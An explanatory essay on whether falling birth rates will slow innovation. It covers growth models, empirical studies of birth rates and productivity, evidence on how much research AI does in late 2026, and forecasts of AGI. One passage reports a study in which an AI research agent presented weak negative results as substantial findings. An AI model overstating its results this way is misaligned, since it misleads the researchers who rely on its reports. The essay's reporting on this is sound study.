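*Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, by the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson, links innovation to the size of the world economy rather than the number of researchers. People find the easiest innovations first, which slows later discovery, but a world with more wealth and knowledge is better at finding new ones. Hanson infers that these two effects have roughly balanced, because economic growth has long been close to exponential. On this view, if the economy shrank to 60% of its peak, innovation would run at no more than 60% of its peak rate.

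In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson used this idea to estimate how much innovation is still to come. He assumed that the world economy doubles every D years until it peaks, then halves every H years forever. Total output during the decline is finite because output keeps halving at a fixed interval. He then asked how long an economy that kept growing would take to produce the same total.

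If output at the peak is 1 a year, the declining economy produces H/ln 2 over its whole future. In T years, the growing economy produces (D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1). Setting the two equal gives

T = D × log2(1 + H/D)

Hanson put D at 23.9 years, roughly the average doubling time since 1980. For H he used population as a stand-in for the economy. At a fertility rate of 1.48, the population halves in two generations of 30 years, so H is 60. The formula then gives

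T = 23.9 × log2(1 + 60/23.9) ≈ 43 years

Hanson assumed that growth would turn to decline in about 30 years, which brings the total to 73 years' worth of innovation. If fertility fell to 1.05, the population would halve every 30 years and the total would be 58 years' worth. At 1.68, the population would halve every 120 years and the total would be 92. In another post, *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he expected the decline to start in about 40 years, which would add ten years to each total.

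Hanson concluded that human-level AI has to arrive, and become cheap enough, before the population decline goes too far. Machines could then replace the missing people and keep the economy growing. Otherwise innovation would almost stop until fertility recovered and the economy grew back, which he thought might take centuries. He expected this deadline to be hard to meet and warned that policies to slow AI would make it harder. In a separate forecast, he guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-level ability across most kinds of thinking, would probably not arrive until 2150.

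Hanson translated his 73 years' worth of innovation into a date of about 2097, but innovation would continue after that. The 43 years' worth that follow the peak are spread over the whole decline, and only about 24 of them would have arrived by 2097. His result is more useful as a limit on how much innovation would happen before the economy started growing again. By his assumptions, human-level AI would arrive around 2086 if it requires another 50 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace, and around 2230 if it requires 70. If it requires 80, it would not arrive before growth resumed.

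### Comparing the two methods

The idea production function gives an estimate in the same units, years of innovation at the old growth rate. If the research workforce shrinks by 1% a year, TFP levels off at 1.96 times its initial level. At the old growth rate of 1.25%, TFP would take about 54 years to rise that much, so the shrinking workforce would produce about 54 years' worth of innovation in total. The table applies the same calculation to Hanson's three rates of decline.

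| Fertility rate | Years for population to halve | Innovation left at the peak, Hanson | Innovation left at the peak, idea production function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 | 28 years' worth | 33 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 | 43 years' worth | 50 years' worth |
| 1.68 | 120 | 62 years' worth | 69 years' worth |

The results are close because the two methods have almost the same structure, so their agreement is not independent evidence that either is right. Hanson suggested that total innovation is proportional to all past economic activity. If technology is a power of that total, his model becomes an idea production function in which the size of the economy replaces research effort and λ is 1. For TFP to grow by 1.25% a year while the economy doubles every 23.9 years, β must be about 2.3, which is very close to 2.4.

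Hanson kept growth at its old rate until the peak and then reversed it abruptly. He acknowledged that this overestimates the innovation still to come, because the real transition will be gradual. In the example in which researcher growth falls to zero by 2060, the slowdown starts earlier, and there are 29 years' worth of innovation before the peak. If the number of researchers then halves every 60 years, about 40 more years' worth follows. The total of about 70 is slightly below Hanson's 73, even though the peak comes a few years later than his.

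The main doubt about Hanson's estimate is that an economy can grow while its population shrinks. If the population falls by 0.6% a year and output per person rises by more than that, the economy still grows. With TFP growth of 1.25% and a fertility rate of 1.68, the economy could keep growing for some time after the population peaked. At a fertility rate of 1.48, it would at first stay roughly the same size. Hanson noted that the economy might shrink more slowly than the population early on, while innovation is still high, but he expected it to shrink faster later, as companies lost the advantages of large-scale production.

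He also assumed that the economy's size determines how much innovation it produces, arguing that governments and firms have long tried to promote innovation locally without much success. But a shrinking economy could raise the share of its people who work in research, which would delay the slowdown.

### Could better institutions make up for fewer researchers?

Some critics believe that how a society organises research matters more than how many people do it. A reader of Hanson's post argued that, with much better institutional support, a world with a tenth of today's population would innovate more than ours does. Shkliarevsky (2022), in *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?*, reports a similar view from Alexey Guzey, a critic of Bloom and his colleagues. Guzey thinks TFP is a poor measure of innovation, that nobody really knows whether research productivity is falling, and that reforming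 research institutions would do more good than spending more on research.

In the idea production function, with a tenth as many researchers and a λ of 0.75, research effort contributes less than a fifth as much to growth. Institutional reforms would have to make research about 5.6 times as productive to keep growth at its old rate, and even that would not be enough for long if ideas keep getting harder to find.

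A single round of reform raises growth only temporarily. If reforms doubled research productivity overnight while the number of researchers stayed constant, TFP growth would jump to 2.5% but fall back to 1.25% within 17 years. If the number of researchers instead shrank by 1% a year, the same reforms would raise the ceiling on TFP from 1.96 to 2.5 times its initial level. In Le Van and colleagues' model, too, more efficient research raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. To hold growth at 1.25% with a constant number of researchers, institutions would have to make research 3% more productive every year, doubling its productivity about every 23 years.

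This reply to the critics assumes that ideas are getting harder to find, but *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* disputes that this is why the return on research is falling. If the paper is right, the true β could be close to zero, as Klüppel and Knott's estimates also suggest. Even then, if researcher numbers fell by 1% a year, growth would halve in 92 years and technology would level off at about five times its present level.

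## Have falling birth rates slowed innovation so far?

Birth rates have fallen in most countries since 1950, so economists can check whether places with fewer births later fell behind. A prominent recent study found that they moved ahead, at least in output per worker. However, all the places it compared could use ideas from the rest of the world, and the number of researchers worldwide kept growing.

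### Baby busts and growth booms

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, compared countries between 1950 and 2020, and also compared 722 US commuting zones (local labour markets). They measured births with the crude birth rate, the number of births a year per 100 people. The worldwide rate fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, so one percentage point is about half of that decline.

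People tend to have fewer children as they get richer, so a simple correlation between low birth rates and high incomes would not show which causes which. Acemoglu and colleagues instead related each place's birth rate to its economic growth about 20 years later, when the children born would be starting their first jobs. They adjusted for differences in initial income and in the numbers of younger and older workers.

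If places with few births had been growing faster anyway, they should have pulled ahead before the smaller cohorts started work. A chart in NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows no such lead. In the 30 years before a cohort entered the workforce, a lower birth rate made almost no difference to output per worker in US commuting zones. Ten years after the cohort started work, output per worker was about 12 log points higher for each percentage point off the birth rate, and after 50 years it was about 30 log points higher. (A log point is a hundredth of a natural logarithm, so 30 log points are about 35%.)

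The main results for a birth rate one percentage point lower are:

| Outcome | Places compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per working-age adult in 2020, by birth rate in 1950 | Countries | 23 log points higher (about 26%) |
| Wage growth from 1960 to 2020, by birth rate in 1940 | US commuting zones | 15 log points higher (about 16%) |
| TFP growth over 30 years | Countries | 15 log points higher (about 16%) |
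| Total GDP | Countries | No statistically significant difference |
| Total earnings | US commuting zones | No statistically significant difference |
| High-tech goods as a share of exports | Countries | Higher |
| Patents for labour-saving technology | Countries and US commuting zones | More |

The wage figures are adjusted for workers' age, education, gender and race, so they do not simply reflect a change in who is working. MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026) estimates that the gain in GDP per working-age adult grows from 22% after 40 years to 29% after 60.

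The result for total output is more surprising, because standard growth models predict that total output falls when the workforce shrinks. In these models, each worker has more machines and so produces more for a while, but firms invest less. Acemoglu and colleagues found that capital stocks rose. They argue that firms respond to a shortage of young workers by developing and adopting labour-saving technology. In US commuting zones with fewer births, employment shifted towards high-tech and other research-intensive industries. The data did not support several other explanations, including more women in paid work, more spending on each child's schooling and a faster move out of farming.

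The TFP result matters most for innovation. Fifteen log points over 30 years is half a percentage point a year, which is large compared with the 1.25% starting rate used to calculate the theoretical slowdown. But a country's TFP also rises when its firms adopt technology invented elsewhere, and for most countries adoption accounts for most of the growth. The patent result is also ambiguous, because a shift towards automation could mean that inventors are working on different problems without finding more ideas overall.

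### The evidence from wartime deaths

Low birth rates make a workforce smaller and older. To separate the two effects, Acemoglu and colleagues compared countries by their losses in the Second World War. Military deaths were mostly of young men, so they left a smaller and older workforce. Civilian deaths reduced the population without changing its age structure much. Countries with more military deaths later had higher GDP per person, while those with more civilian deaths had lower. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a scarcity of young workers, rather than a smaller population, leads firms to automate.

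This is less reassuring about depopulation than the main result. If fertility stays at the same low level for long enough, the population will keep shrinking without getting much older, so young workers would stop becoming scarcer relative to older ones. The result for civilian deaths needs caution, though, because the countries that lost many civilians often lost cities and factories too.

### How convincing is the study?

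Science Media Center Germany, which collects experts' comments on new research, asked three economists about the study. In *Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum*, Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig (2026) disagreed about how convincing the historical analysis is. They were unsure whether the results apply to today's demographic change, but the study did show that low birth rates do not have to cause economic losses.

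Klaus Prettner, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, praised the study's 20-year lag and its use of wartime deaths, and thought it had plausibly shown that past declines in births did not hold back economic development. He did not find the conclusion entirely new, since earlier research had identified several ways societies make up for fewer births, such as higher employment, better education for smaller cohorts and more investment in infrastructure. Some of these differ from the explanation Acemoglu and colleagues prefer, and they affect how long the benefit can last, because employment and schooling both have upper limits.

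The NBER summary describes the results as robust to controls for education, urbanisation and regional trends, but the economics blogger Noah Smith was more sceptical. He points out that the estimate for countries shrinks as the study adds controls, and that it loses statistical significance in the main version of the analysis and only just keeps it in another. If the factors researchers can measure explain part of the effect, factors they left out may explain more. Smith's example is the quality of a country's institutions, which Acemoglu has spent much of his career presenting as the main cause of prosperity.

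Smith also objects to the claim that low birth rates had "no negative impact" on total GDP. The study did not find a loss, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

The wage results for US commuting zones hold up better when the study adds controls, but Smith doubts that birth rates caused them. Coastal cities such as Boston and San Francisco had few births in 1940 and fast wage growth after 1970. Talented people and high-tech companies were also moving to these cities after 1970, which would have raised wages whatever the earlier birth rate. Adjusting for education does not fully solve this problem, because two graduates can differ greatly in skill.

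Other studies have reached different results. Smith cites Maestas, Mullen and Powell, who found that productivity grew more slowly in US states that aged faster between 1980 and 2010, and Aksoy and colleagues, who linked low fertility to slower growth in rich countries between 1970 and 2014. Acemoglu and colleagues argue in an appendix that the finding about US states is not robust. On balance, the evidence is fairly good that countries with falling birth rates have avoided large losses in output per worker, but weaker that fewer births made them more productive.

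### Today's birth rates are much lower

Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, objects to using data from 1950 or even 1980 to predict the effects of today's fertility. Over a century, a fertility rate of 1.56 shrinks a population to 40% of its original size, while a rate of 0.75 shrinks it to 3.5%, yet a statistical analysis may treat both as low fertility.

Measuring changes in the birth rate in percentage points adds to the problem. A fall of one percentage point in the world's crude birth rate would have meant about a quarter fewer births in 1950, but would mean almost 60% fewer from today's rate of 1.71%. Firms may not respond to both changes in the same way.

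Smith also cites a 2025 study by Hayashi, which found that lower birth rates seemed to help countries with fertility above replacement and harm those already below it. Acemoglu and colleagues dispute this result as well. But if Hayashi is right, an average over seven decades would combine a benefit most countries have already had with a harm many are only starting to face.

### Growth per working-age adult

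The choice of measure also affects how well ageing countries seem to be doing. In *The Wealth of Working Nations* (2025), Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao showed that growth in GDP per person and growth in GDP per working-age adult used to move together, but have diverged because of ageing.

The two measures are linked by a simple sum:

growth of GDP per person ≈ growth of GDP per working-age adult + growth of the working-age share

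Suppose GDP per working-age adult keeps growing by 1.5% a year while the working-age share of the population starts to shrink by 0.5% a year. GDP per person then grows by only about 1% a year. Someone who looked only at GDP per person could mistake the effect of a growing share of retirees for a slowdown in innovation. In a Hoover Institution podcast, Fernández-Villaverde said that shrinking working-age populations would force economists to rethink how they measure economic performance.

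GDP per working-age adult is therefore the better of the two measures for judging whether ageing countries are still becoming more productive. But it does not measure innovation, because it also rises when more adults take jobs or firms buy more machines. Smith would prefer output per hour worked, and he criticises Acemoglu and colleagues for calling their measure GDP per worker when it includes everyone aged 20 to 70, employed or not. He adds that GDP per person is still the right measure of living standards, since workers have to support the retired.

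### Why national data cannot test the worldwide claim

The theory behind the demographic slowdown does not predict that a country with few births will fall behind its neighbours. The reason is easiest to see if growth in each country has a shared part and a local part:

growth in country i = w + b × (birth rate of country i) + other local factors

Here w is the growth that every country gets from the world's new ideas, and b is the effect of a country's own birth rate on its growth. Economists who compare two countries over the same years subtract one growth rate from the other, which cancels out w. The comparison can estimate b, but it can't show whether fewer births worldwide would lower w. Acemoglu and colleagues could therefore be right about b even if the world is heading for a slowdown.

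For example, suppose a country employs 1% of the world's researchers and loses a fifth of them. World research effort falls by 0.2%. With a λ of 0.75, TFP growth from new ideas drops from 1.25% a year to about 1.248% in every country. If all countries lost a fifth of their researchers, growth would drop at once to about 1.06%. A comparison between countries would show no effect in either case.

In practice, ideas do not spread instantly or completely, so a country that does little research may lag somewhat. The problem is worse for US commuting zones, because people, companies and ideas move even more easily within a country than between countries. As Smith notes, a company that patents a robot in Boston can use it in Gary, Indiana. Many of the areas that use the most robots are manufacturing centres such as Detroit, wherever the robots were designed.

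Spillovers could also hide a benefit of worker shortages. If a shortage in one country leads its firms to invent better robots, countries with plenty of young workers can buy them too. Comparing the countries would then understate how much the shortage had helped. A worldwide shortage might encourage labour-saving inventions everywhere, and firms might hire a larger share of the remaining workforce to do research.

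But a country with few births can sell its inventions to growing markets abroad, an option the world as a whole doesn't have. Smith argues that people are buyers as well as workers, so a smaller population weakens the incentive to innovate. He cites earlier work by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, which found that larger markets lead to more new drugs. If population falls worldwide, the demand that seems to have helped individual countries innovate could therefore weaken.

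The data from 1950 to 2020 also include no sustained fall in world population that shrank the research workforce, which is the event that worries growth economists. Research employment grew throughout the period in the countries that did most of the world's research, and the world's largest birth cohorts are still at school. The last sustained fall in world population was during the plague of the fourteenth century, long before research was a profession.

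### What evidence would bear on the world as a whole?

The most direct test would compare the growth of worldwide research effort with the growth of technology at the frontier, where no country can catch up by copying another. The slowdown in rich countries' research employment after 2002 is too small for such a test. If research employment growth had fallen everywhere as it did in the United States, from 3.2% to 2.1% a year, the idea production function with the same λ and a β of 2.4 would imply that TFP growth fell from 1% to about 0.92% over 12 years. Recessions and measurement errors change TFP growth by far more than that.

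Populations that had little contact with each other come closer to separate worlds, because each relied mostly on its own discoveries. In 1993, Michael Kremer found faster technological progress in regions with faster population growth, a result Smith cites against Acemoglu and colleagues. This supports the link between people and ideas, but better technology also let early societies feed more people, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Early inventors were mostly farmers and craftsmen, so their record may be a poor guide to laboratories that can choose how many researchers to hire.

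A more modern test would look at a single field in which the number of researchers fell worldwide for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects, such as a war or a sudden loss of funding. If progress in the field slowed compared with similar fields, that would be evidence that the number of researchers matters. If it did not, the remaining researchers probably took over the most valuable work. This test would not account for ideas that come from other fields, and people who leave one field often join another, whereas depopulation would shrink all fields together.

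There will be no global test of whether falling birth rates slow innovation until the 2040s, when the number of people entering the pool of potential researchers starts to shrink. By then, AI may be doing enough research to hide the effect.

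## How much research can AI do today?

In late 2026, AI completes some research tasks without people, mostly in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the result quickly. In most other research it helps people, who still choose the questions and judge the answers. This matters for depopulation because where AI only helps people, the gains still depend on how many researchers there are.

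### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a particular function equals zero. Its proof sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

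Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. By the next day, Lean users had certified it as correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists their checks. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as stated in a standard form that experts had vetted beforehand. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

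*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had them combine two different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he found the setting in which the same combination might work for the full problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him.

He gave one example. The proof is based on an argument by Stepanov, which solves a related problem using the number of times a function equals zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. The simplified version led the pair to imitate it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

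People also supplied the mathematics that Claude built on. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The proof is therefore a case of AI helping an expert, although the AI did much of the hardest work.

In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results that needed far less guidance. Most came from a single prompt, so people contributed little beyond the question. Torres counts 377 results in total, while Williams counts 706 significant ones. For some well-defined problems, AI now does the whole search for a proof, though a list of successes does not show how often the model failed.

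In September, OpenAI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each. Williams reports that on the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

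A correct proof adds less to the stock of useful ideas when nobody understands it. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he did not release an ordinary paper. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years. Other AI systems may be able to build on the proof sooner than people can.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. Developers have improved models at mathematics and coding largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best when a computer can check each attempt immediately. Williams therefore leaves open whether the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis would carry over to much outside abstract fields.

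### AI research

AI companies use their models to develop the next ones. If AI could replace people in AI development, it could improve itself and then speed up research in other fields. Companies keep much of their data private, so the best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing staff and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

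The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, or about two years of earlier progress per year. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's figure may be higher because its earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

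Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused it. If progress is now twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be multiplying the speed of progress by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). The multiplier would be about 1.2 if progress is 1.3 times as fast, which is METR's lower figure, and about 2.1 if it is three times as fast.

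Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that only results from the internal models rule this out.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, made another estimate from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce (Kwa 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, they added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. Research output has risen less than eightfold, because coding is only part of the job. But in every economic model that Kwa tried, coding agents (AI systems that program by themselves) had more than doubled what each researcher gets done. The estimate assumes that the new code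 is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Both estimates describe researchers who work faster with AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

The companies themselves report that their models work more independently on some tasks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague prompt. Post-training shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. OpenAI advertised that this saved its researchers several weeks. Yet OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that no model in the GPT-5.6 family reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

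Anthropic said in June that people were making only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research, and that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. But a count of decisions is a poor measure of who leads the research, because people who make only 5 decisions in 100 are still in charge if those 5 determine which projects go ahead.

### Can AI come up with the ideas?

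Two recent studies gave AI more of the work that people usually keep for themselves, and in both it did poorly.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that in most tests of AI research, a model has to improve a known score that a computer can measure. These tests don't assess whether the model can choose which hypotheses to test, or whether it can recognise that an approach has failed.

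To cover these, Kirgis and colleagues set a broader task. They gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked it to write a publishable paper on each. It had six days for each question, with $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments and full internet access. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed its work.

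The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent understood the questions and proposed approaches much like the authors' own, but dropped them after testing them on small datasets, some of them artificial. It presented the weak negative results as substantial findings.

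More time or money would probably not have helped much. The agent spent less than half of its budget for running the model and finished with hours to spare. On each question, it gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach again. It also asked other AI systems to review its drafts. In dozens of rounds, no review recommended acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the authors later found. The agent responded mostly by adding caveats and could not turn the criticism into better research.

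Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The study is small, though, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But anonymous peer review has serious problems too. The AI system AI Scientist-v2 got one of its three papers past the acceptance threshold of a conference workshop, but when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed so often that about half the accepted papers would have failed a second round. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

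METR's own tests support the same conclusion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on tasks relevant to AI research. In METR's earlier tests, the length of task the best models could complete, measured by how long people take, doubled every four months. The new version adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

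A common explanation, which fits the evidence so far, is that AI does well where a computer can check the answer and badly where someone has to use judgement. Kirgis and colleagues point to several experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed, measurable target, such as the speed of training a small language model. But quick checking helps only if at least one of the agent's attempts uses a good idea.

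Claude did contribute new ideas to the Riemann proof, but an expert had first directed it to a promising approach. The tests may understate what AI can do inside AI companies, because these companies have stronger, unreleased models and can run their models on far more computing power than outside testers can afford. The tests are also dated, because Anthropic has since released successors to the model that Kirgis and colleagues mainly used.

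### Science at large

In most other sciences, AI works as an assistant, so its contribution depends on how much more people get done with it. If it saves a scientist five hours in a 40-hour week, the same work takes 35 hours, and the scientist can do about 14% more in a full week. If all scientists gained that much and spent the saved time on equally productive research, the effect would be like having about 14% more scientists.

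Saved time can differ from added value, though. For example, a researcher may use AI to quickly build an interactive data display that would otherwise have taken a long time. The time saved looks large, but without AI the researcher might never have built the display. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers earlier in the year, including researchers and academics, and asked how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked.

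The gain also depends on which stages of research AI speeds up. A group that thinks of 12 hypotheses a year and tests 10 adds 2 to its backlog. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses to 24 but doesn't speed up testing, the group still tests only 10 and adds 14 to its backlog, although it may choose better ones to test.

### Laboratory and field work

Much of this testing is physical. A chemist has to make a compound before measuring its properties, and an ecologist may have to wait for the next breeding season. AI can plan the work and analyse the data, but it cannot speed up cell division or crop growth. Laboratory robots can take over repetitive steps such as moving liquids between containers, which saves labour without shortening the wait. People still do most of the preparation, repairs and unusual procedures.

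Slow experiments also make it harder to train AI to do this research. Reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where success takes a long time to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. A computer can check thousands of attempted proofs while a biologist waits for one culture to grow, so a model gets far less feedback from biology than from mathematics.

AI can sometimes make an experiment unnecessary. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists previously determined one at a time in the laboratory. But AlphaFold learned from the many shapes biologists had already measured. In fields without such data, somebody has to do the experiments first.

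### Which tasks still need people?

The table gives a rough division of research tasks in late 2026. "Alone" means a person sets the task and AI does the rest.

| Research task | How much AI does |
|---|---|
| Solving a well-defined mathematical problem | Sometimes alone |
| Writing and running the code for a computer experiment | Alone |
| Improving a fixed, measurable target in software | Alone, in some cases better than experts |
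| Proving a famous conjecture | With an expert's guidance |
| Developing a leading AI model | With researchers, who work faster as a result |
| Everyday scientific work | With scientists, who choose the questions and judge the answers |
| Answering an open-ended question in AI research well enough for a leading conference | Hardly at all |
| Judging whether an open-ended question has a good enough answer | Hardly at all |
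| Carrying out a new kind of physical experiment | Hardly at all |

Students and junior staff used to do much of the research work that AI now does alone. Apart from physical experiments, the tasks that AI hardly does are mostly the work of experienced researchers. A research group with good AI could therefore manage with fewer newcomers for a while, which would soften the first effects of smaller birth cohorts. But today's newcomers would also replace experienced researchers as they retire. If groups hire fewer newcomers and AI does not learn to judge research well, there would be too few experienced researchers a few decades later.

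## When is AI expected to do research without people?

Forecasts of when AI will replace researchers range from 2027 to the 22nd century. Part of the gap is real disagreement, but much of it arises because forecasters are predicting different events.

### What the forecasts are about

Some forecasts do not define the event they predict. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the prediction comes without a definition, which will make it hard to score in a year's time.

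The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose to do. An automated coder exists once the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). A superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Both definitions cover only work inside AI companies, so a system could meet them and still be unable to replace a chemist.

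General human-level AI covers every field, but usually only the desk work in each. The group's version, top-expert-dominating AI, matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It need not automate research, because a technology can transform an economy while people still make the discoveries.

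The most demanding event is the automation of all science, including laboratory work and fieldwork. It is the one that matters for depopulation, because smaller birth cohorts will reduce the number of researchers in every field. General AI would come close to it, because people with much less training than today's scientists could carry out experiments under its direction. An automated AI researcher matters mainly because it might build general AI, and forecasters disagree about how long that would take.

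### Forecasts for AI research

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 10 November 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

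The biggest reason the forecasters changed their minds was METR's report on Anthropic, which implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

Other forecasts moved less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 unless someone slows development down. An older and simpler model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), puts 99% automation of AI research and development at around 2032.

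The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments took that advice and kept the restrictions for decades, development would stall, and these forecasts assign no probability to that outcome.

### Forecasts for general AI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most useful survey for the demographic question because it includes the probability that AGI will not have arrived by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's results from April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five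 times as much to run as human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The widely quoted date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying by 0.8 puts it back:

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance of AGI by then |
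|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' answers imply about a 60% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2050 and a 20% chance that it will not have arrived by 2100. Their overall median is around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two questions, which may not match any single expert's view. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, also gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives by 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it does.

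Forecasters on the platform Metaculus give a much earlier date. Their median for AGI was 2031 in February 2026, with a 25% chance by 2027, according to *AGI Timelines* (2026). A copy of the Metaculus page on Longterm Wiki from around that time shows August 2032, from about 1,800 forecasters. The question also requires some physical skill, such as assembling a car from instructions, but a system could pass those tests without being able to run a biology laboratory. Anyone can join Metaculus, so its forecasters may be unusually interested in AI.

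Surveys of AI researchers show how much the wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap arose within one group answering nearly the same question, although Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) attributes most disagreement about AGI dates to definitions. Neither date deserves much trust, although the later one leaves more than half of the probability after 2100.

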